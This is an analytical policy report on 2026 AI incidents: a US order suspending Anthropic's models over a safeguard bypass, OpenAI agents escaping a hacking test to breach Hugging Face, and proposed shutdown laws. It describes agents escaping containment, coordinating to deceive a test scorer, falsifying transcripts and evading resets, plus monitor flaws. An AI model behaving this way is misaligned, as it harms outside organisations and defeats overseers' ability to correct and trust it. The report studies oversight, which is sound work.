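David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarised. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler later denied that Jassy's call had decided the matter, telling the House committee that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks".

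Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, described a narrow flaw that had been used to find a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The company said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that outside testers and its own staff, with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute taking part, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

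After reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Those eight included two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American export order can't stop people in China from using Kimi K2.7.

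If this is right, r in the decision rule was close to zero for the harm that Amazon had demonstrated, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could use any of the other models. The government could still argue that Amazon's report showed only what its researchers had tried. A bypass that yields ordinary results on an easy target might do much more harm on a hard one, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at exploiting software than any other model. Nobody outside could be sure on 12 June what else the bypass made possible. That uncertainty is a good reason to investigate urgently, and perhaps to restrict something for a few days, but the argument depends on what the bypass might have done.

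Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own results, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without Amazon's report, but the government published no evidence. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for the department. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after 12 June.

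The claim that Anthropic refused to cooperate has some support. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. So the company probably had some warning, which is more than the Pentagon gave it about the facts behind the March designation. But Anthropic said that by 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, and a company can't properly answer a technical finding without the technical details. The four House members asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix it. If the company had received both and still refused even a short pause, the case for an order would be much stronger.

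### Smaller orders that were available

Lutnick could have dealt with the two models separately. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 was meant to have fewer safeguards, and Anthropic controlled the risk by choosing who could use it. The flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was therefore little evidence about whether Mythos 5's users could be trusted. The government had a separate worry about those users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That worry could justify removing one or more partners, but not stopping an American bank from using Mythos 5 to check its own software.

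For Fable 5, the obvious narrow measure was a better filter. Anthropic trained one during the talks and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding, so it still burdens programmers a little. Training it took time, but Anthropic had already set its existing classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it could probably have made them stricter overnight. Lutnick could have ordered the stricter settings on 12 June, with a deadline for the permanent repair and a shutdown if the company missed it.

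The order also had no end date and no stated conditions for lifting it. Malaysia's regulator, by contrast, told xAI that Grok could return once effective safeguards were in place. Six days into the shutdown, the House members were still asking what criteria Commerce would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide.

In practice, the review was fast. Anthropic and officials talked daily, and the restriction lasted eighteen days, compared with twenty-nine for ChatGPT in Italy. But the speed depended on Anthropic negotiating with the department that had imposed the order, and the administration had reason not to do lasting damage to a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars. A small developer that received the same letter would have had the same legal rights but much less bargaining power.

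### The terms of return

| Lutnick's letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Powers he kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign national | The same | Criminal and civil penalties |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for more than 100 listed US institutions, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | To change the scope if circumstances change, and the list at any time |
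| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | To reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that he had determined "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the listed institutions, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Under the final letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other partners would get Mythos 5.

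Anthropic published a longer set of promises. Before broadly releasing any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers access to the model and its safeguards. It will also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of the safeguards, let them test the fixes, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Government testers can check whether the filter works, and CAISI has done so, but hardly anyone else can. The improved filter has a stated success rate, but there is no measure for Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future protocols, and Lutnick alone decides whether the company has kept it. Outside researchers can submit new bypasses through a programme run by Anthropic, which also reviews them. An independent laboratory with the right to test the filter and publish the results would have given the public and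 the company some protection against a bad decision by the department.

Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how severe a bypass is. It would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic is helping to write the scale after losing a product over this case, so others should test it on cases where the company has no stake. Still, if officials and developers had agreed on such a scale by June, they could have argued about a score rather than whether a "cyber weapon" existed.

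### Political leverage or improvisation

The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, and some officials were pleased by the order. Hegseth wrote that every passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Commerce sent the letter only to Anthropic, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the department had no plans to restrict comparable models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the danger was real, other labs with similar models should have received letters too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell a safety concern from an attempt to crush a company the government disliked.

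The terms for bringing the models back online are also suspicious. A government worried about one bypass would ask for a fix and a test of it. Lutnick also obtained a commitment on future models, which had nothing to do with that bypass.

However, there is better evidence that officials were sincere and improvising. The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Two weeks after the letter, the administration also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. A sceptic could reply that officials did this to look even-handed after two weeks of criticism, though it was a drastic way to do so. Mythos 5 went back first to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, as one would expect if officials were worried about cyberattacks.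 Officials let Fable 5 return once Anthropic had fixed it. An administration that wanted to ruin the company could have kept the restriction through the autumn, with very little risk from the courts.

The government's changes of direction also look more like confusion than a plan. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Ten days later Lutnick imposed a worldwide licence requirement. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the move "baffling", because the same administration was loosening controls on sales of advanced chips to China. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argued that most agencies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so officials can only crack down or do nothing.

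The order was probably a sincere response to a real report, made by people who lacked both the facts and a suitable legal tool. If so, the hope of making Anthropic submit would be a secondary purpose, not the predominant one, under the Strasbourg court's test. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a strongly critical article from a left-leaning think tank, concedes that another administration might have done something similar.

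But officials soon found the order useful as leverage over other companies. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path laid out in the executive order. Within five weeks, then, an emergency measure against one flaw had become a standing threat to the whole industry. This isn't pretext in the strict sense, because Kessler said it openly.

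### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, it had no order or letter to take to court. Its lawyers certainly knew that Lutnick had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier, but nobody can prove that OpenAI would otherwise have refused.

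Trump's executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for this sort of review. Developers could give the government a new frontier model up to 30 days before release and help officials choose trusted partners for early access. An article in Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully make this a compulsory licence without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. Commerce avoided that obstacle by using an export statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary approval system in all but name. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion.

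The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. It wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, or whether a developer that took part could still share a model with a foreign government.

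The government can argue for keeping the exact tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials feared most. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, since a company can know who decides, how long the decision may take and how to appeal without seeing the test questions. India's Supreme Court required the government there to publish shutdown orders so that people could challenge them. The same reasoning applies to a developer trying to find out whether its next release needs US government approval.

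Since then, the administration has relied on a separate voluntary accord with large AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor would supply some of the independent checking that the June terms lacked. But the accord doesn't limit what Commerce may do with another letter. Setting such a limit would take a statute, which several bills in Congress propose.

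### The concentration-of-power objection

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to governments or companies keeping dangerous models from most people, because each restriction leaves the best models with a few firms and agencies. Those few gain an economic and political advantage and decide who else gets access. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee becoming a trusted partner before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. Nothing published would prevent this, and the public would not know about it if officials kept the list of partners secret.

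The same objection applies to Anthropic. It chose who got the first Mythos. When it launched Fable 5, it also switched some requests to the weaker model without telling the user, if they looked like attempts at distillation. AI researchers complained that this misled people and hampered open research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter. So if the government had stayed out, a company would still have held much of this power, with no duty to publish its reasons either.

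The Stimson Center proposes working on defences instead, such as repairing known flaws faster. It points out that the administration was restricting models in the name of cybersecurity while proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also argues that restrictions gain little time. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, are six to nine months behind the best closed ones.

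Six months can matter a great deal, though. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that defenders such as Mozilla used private access to Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them, and that a few weeks' lead may have been enough. Without a restriction, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. Even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

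Restricting access therefore complements strengthening defences, provided that the restriction ends. Counting from April 2026, Lambert's estimate would put an open model as capable as the first Mythos between October 2026 and January 2027. From then on, keeping a model of that level from the public prevents very little harm, while the people on the list keep their advantage over everyone else. Officials could have used that estimate to set an end date in the June order, and required anyone who wanted to extend the order to show that open models had not caught up.

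## How OpenAI and Anthropic contained their own agents in 2026

Ten days after Fable 5 came back online, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that they were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the agents had escaped the test environment.

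OpenAI decided what to restrict, for how long, and when the repairs were good enough. No government ordered it to contain the agents, though legislators introduced a shutdown bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also halted some of its own tests that summer.

### From the first alert to the last copy

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
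|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to a hacking test. They advise that it can continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline and rebuild it with tighter controls |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
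| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, tells Hugging Face, stops the tests and cuts its research systems' access to the internet |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | By this date OpenAI has shut down all work it knows of on the family of models mainly responsible, and locked away their weights |
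| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version running and shuts it down |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and two outside research groups publish theirs |

Hugging Face took several protective steps before it knew who was behind the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their own access tokens. These steps were right whoever the attacker was, and the burden fell mostly on Hugging Face.

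Other companies' safety filters slowed Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. It first gave its attack logs to leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own servers, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Guardrails are also a form of containment, and in this case they hindered the victim. Hugging Face didn't argue against guardrails, but it advised other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

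Hugging Face couldn't switch the agents off, because only whoever was running them could. An order to every AI company to stop running agents would have reached the one responsible, but it would also have stopped an enormous amount of harmless work. It would have been far less disruptive to ask every company testing models on hacking to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face and suspend those tests over the weekend.

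OpenAI had more reason than most companies to check whether its own agents were responsible. Eleven days before Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI staff had found that agents in a hacking test had seized control of an internal service. Hugging Face now described an attacker that seemed to be built on security-research software. The two companies were in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. If the two security teams had compared evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier, provided that Hugging Face had noticed the name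 by then.

### What the delay cost

The delay after 16 July probably did Hugging Face little harm, since the company had already shut the attackers out. It did more harm to OpenAI, whose own research systems were under attack by agents from 13 to 19 July. The agents ended up with full control of a group of its servers.

The delay that did the harm came earlier. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped until it understood what the agents were doing, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. In the decision rule, c was about as low as it ever gets, because no customer was using the test. It wasn't zero, since OpenAI runs such tests to learn what safeguards a model needs before release. But delaying a test by a week does little harm, so even a modest probability of danger would have justified it.

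The on-call staff have a defence. A hacking test is supposed to produce alarming logs, and the activity they saw that day was inside OpenAI's research network. An internal team had seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know how far the agents were communicating with one another. The defence is much weaker after 5 July, when staff knew that agents had taken over a service. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet the day after that. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical reading of the company's report, faults staff for not halting the work or passing the information to their superiors. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

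By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An organisation can't replace a stolen password until it knows about the theft, so slow disclosure prolongs the danger to people outside OpenAI.

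### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's restrictions soon went beyond the models that had attacked Hugging Face. It had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves) on its latest models intended for release.

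| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Eleven days, ending on 1 October |
| What had to happen first | Stronger and better-tested research systems, wider monitoring and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Repairs to flaws found in testing, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no internet access during training |
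| Who checked | OpenAI, through its own safety governance | OpenAI, using teams of its own AI agents |

OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that the August pause did not stop all research, training or products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued, some work on Astra had moved to more secure systems, and much of the rest had to wait its turn. OpenAI moved safety research first, which makes sense because stopping the work needed to fix the problem would prolong the pause.

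The largest run was to stay on hold until OpenAI had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment (that the model would do what its developers intended). That is a sensible aim but a poor condition for lifting a restriction, because outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has met it. On 26 August, OpenAI described the run as still on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, as it later disclosed in *Path to Astra*.

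Twenty-three days later, another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused again. The new escape is evidence that OpenAI had been too confident in the August repairs. It doesn't prove that the repairs were careless, since it may have depended on a different weakness.

The September pause has ended. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length that OpenAI stated, which puts the start on 20 September. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which may simply be a 20 that lost its zero.)

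Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It concluded that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This test is a better basis for resuming than a promise, but the claim is carefully limited. It does not rule out a route that is difficult to use, or one that the monitors would detect only after an agent had got out.

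Anthropic's halt is harder to assess. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting an evaluation also reduces safety in one way, because the company learns less about what its model can do. The longer such a halt lasts, the stronger the case for running the test somewhere safer.

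### A graded response to lost control

OpenAI could contain its agents by switching off its own machines. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for cases where that isn't enough. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response will help, so he would work beforehand to make such cases less likely, for example by ensuring that power stations have physical off-switches that no software can override.

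The costly cases are either adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against human control and will adapt to whatever people do. Officials should escalate step by step, with higher authority for each step, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In an accidental case, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, the trouble stops once the systems are disconnected. These cases need a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices collapse.

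Gruetzemacher then sorts the responses by how much they disrupt.

| Class | Disruption | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems deployed against the threat | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
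| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher's rule for moving up a class is that the incident should have done roughly as much damage as the response would do. This is a form of proportionality, but it is wrong to measure damage already done. Suppose that shutting down a network would do 100 units of damage, and that an incident does 1 unit on the first day, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Total damage passes 100 only on the seventh day, when it reaches 127, and the eighth day alone will add 128. Officials should have acted well before that. If the incident is already over, no amount of past damage justifies a shutdown. For Class 2, he instead compares the harm of the response with the threat, which is the better test.

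At the top of the scale, he accepts catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. He expects a Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He would therefore use it only if humans were about to be disempowered, and he asks for extremely confident verification and the highest political authority.

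A calculation with invented numbers shows why he needs those conditions. Suppose that losing control would kill eight billion people, and that the shutdown would certainly prevent this but kill 100 million. Under the decision rule, the shutdown would be justified if the probability of losing control were anything above 1.25%. An official who thought that probability was 2% could kill 100 million people and still be following the rule. The Siracusa Principles keep the right to life in force even in an emergency that threatens the nation, and it is very hard to see how such a shutdown could comply with them.

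Gruetzemacher also concedes, in a footnote, that very confident verification may not arrive quickly. He suggests that protocols may be needed for shutting down by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. Such protocols would remove the human check from the decision where a false alarm does the most harm. His proposals to stockpile food and strengthen supply chains are much easier to support, because they reduce the harm a shutdown would do and would also help in other disasters.

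### Recognising the class in time

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that the response should still work if both are poor. That is plausible for Class 0, where a mistaken shutdown wastes some of a company's computing time, but much less plausible for higher classes, because officials must know what kind of incident they face before they can choose a proportionate measure.

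The July attack belongs at the bottom of his scale, if it counts as a loss of control at all, because OpenAI could stop its agents without outside help. In his example of a Class 0 case, an agent in a data centre spreads malicious software, and its developers detect and terminate the agent.

It is harder to decide whether the attack was adversarial or accidental. METR, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI models, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. The report found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This looks more like the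 emergent coordination that Gruetzemacher calls accidental than like a plan to escape human control.

But the agents also adapted to restrictions, as an adversary would. On 5 July OpenAI in effect tripped a circuit breaker when it took the compromised service offline, repaired it and restarted it. Agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. On 19 July, agents from a different model regained control of the service using material that earlier agents had left behind. Gruetzemacher warns of this when he says that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat puts everyone back where they started. OpenAI had used a quick reset, which suits an accident, on agents that could work around it.

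A better way to choose would be to look first at what happens after a restriction and consider motive later. If agents get around one restriction, the next should stay until someone has tested it, whatever the agents are trying to achieve. Staff can see within hours whether agents have got around a restriction, but establishing a motive takes far longer. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI, spread over nearly three weeks, and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, but they still had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. The attack had begun less than three days after the first message on the agents' main message board.

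OpenAI has since adopted a rule for the most severe alerts that doesn't depend on classifying the incident. Its monitors page staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test run because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page, which matches Gruetzemacher's advice that a circuit breaker should fail safe.

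In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With a 30-minute limit, that would have been ample time. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so it is unsurprising that they can detect it. The next incident may look different, and staff who get many false alarms may start dismissing alerts.

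The 30-minute rule is defensible because a false alarm does so little harm, but nobody could justify the rule for a national network. Class 0 measures should therefore be automatic and frequent, while a Class 1 or 2 measure needs evidence that, judging by July, may take weeks to assemble.

### Who checks a company that stops itself

A company has little reason to use safety as a pretext for containing its own model, because doing so loses it revenue and puts it behind its rivals. (It might blame safety for a delay with another cause, such as a model that isn't good enough, but there is no sign of that here.) The same losses give it reasons to stop late, disclose little and restart early. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who want a test to finish will tend to find the innocent explanation of an alert more convincing.

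OpenAI's record is mixed. In July it was late to stop, but it told the public within a day of identifying its agents. It later published an embarrassing account of the warning signs, which Axios drew on for *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also accepted significant delays to its research. But it took 22 days to disclose that the September pause had ended, and during that time outsiders had no reason to ask whether the repairs were adequate.

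The METR and Redwood investigation was a real check on part of this. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tests. The outside researchers read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, comes closer to that conclusion. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that are trying to deceive the people testing them.

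But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the researchers were asked to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives a wider official period, starting on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did but were not asked to judge why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or whether it was safe to restart on 7 July.

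OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although the researchers said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but investigators who depend on companies to invite them back aren't fully independent.

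A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. Investigators would then no longer depend on a company inviting them. METR itself has asked for more than it got in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users, broke out of tests or faked results.

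On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who are always present could catch problems that arise between occasional reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the assessment ended on 16 March, before the first known sign of OpenAI's agents misusing the internal service on 20 April.

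Embedding evaluators is not enough, though. An embedded evaluator who had seen the alert of 27 June could have asked OpenAI to stop the test, but the company could have refused. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

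Outside evaluators would be most useful when a company wants to restart a model it has stopped. The company should be able to stop a model immediately on its own authority, since a mistaken stop does little harm to anyone else. Before the company restarts the model, outside evaluators should test the repairs and be free to publish the results. This requirement could make companies less willing to pause, so regulators could apply it only after a model has harmed someone outside the company. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed outside testers before restarting the models involved in the July attack, but could still have stopped an unrelated training run on a hunch and resumed it the next morning.

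## Legal powers to shut down AI systems

OpenAI could stop its own agents because it ran the machines and accepted that something had gone wrong. If a company denies the danger or can't be reached, the government needs its own legal power to act. The US government improvised one in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed powers written for the purpose, and the EU's AI Act already contains some.

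### Where the three texts stand

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for protecting essential computer networks and brings data centres under them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the clause. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other MPs as sponsors, drawn from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, plus one independent.

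The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June, but the Bill went to the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a longer version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. This version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers companies that deploy AI on a large scale and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison for people who break the rules. Peers can't hold votes in Grand Committee, so they could add the clause to the Bill at that stage only if nobody objected. The government had not endorsed Sobel's version, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

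On 19 October the government put forward an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with details left to later regulations. In a critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A power to inspect a model does not include the power to switch it off, and the shutdown clause still seems to be only a proposal.

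In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The provisions described below come from the sponsors' draft, dated 13 July (U.S. Congress, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack eight days after that date, so the attack gave the bill publicity but did not inspire it. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

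Of the texts covered in this section, only the EU's AI Act is law. Articles 79 to 81 let national authorities restrict an AI system, and Article 93 lets the European Commission act against general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to use its powers since August 2026. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, which limits what national authorities can do.

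### What the texts contain and leave out

| | UK clause | US bill | EU Articles 79–81 | EU Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system has helped to compromise a network, with catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | An AI system presents a risk and breaches the Act | A provider has breached its duties, or a model poses a systemic risk at EU level |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds to believe | **Left out**: the Secretary "determines" | Sufficient reason to evaluate, then a finding of breach | Serious and substantiated concern for mitigation measures; **left out** for withdrawal |
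| Who decides | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | National authority, then the Commission in a dispute | Commission |
| Measures | Shutdown of an AI system or a data centre; throttling **left out** | From suspending one account to full shutdown | Correction, restriction, withdrawal, recall | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal, recall |
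| Notice and reasons | Report to Parliament within seven days; reasons to the operator only after forced action | Report to Congress without a deadline; reasons to the company **left out** | Exact grounds, and a hearing first unless the matter is urgent | The same |
| Time limit | **Left out** | **Left out** | **Left out** | **Left out** |
| Court review | High Court, mentioned only for forced action | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | National courts | EU courts |
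| Compensation | High Court may order it | **Left out** | **Left out** | **Left out** |
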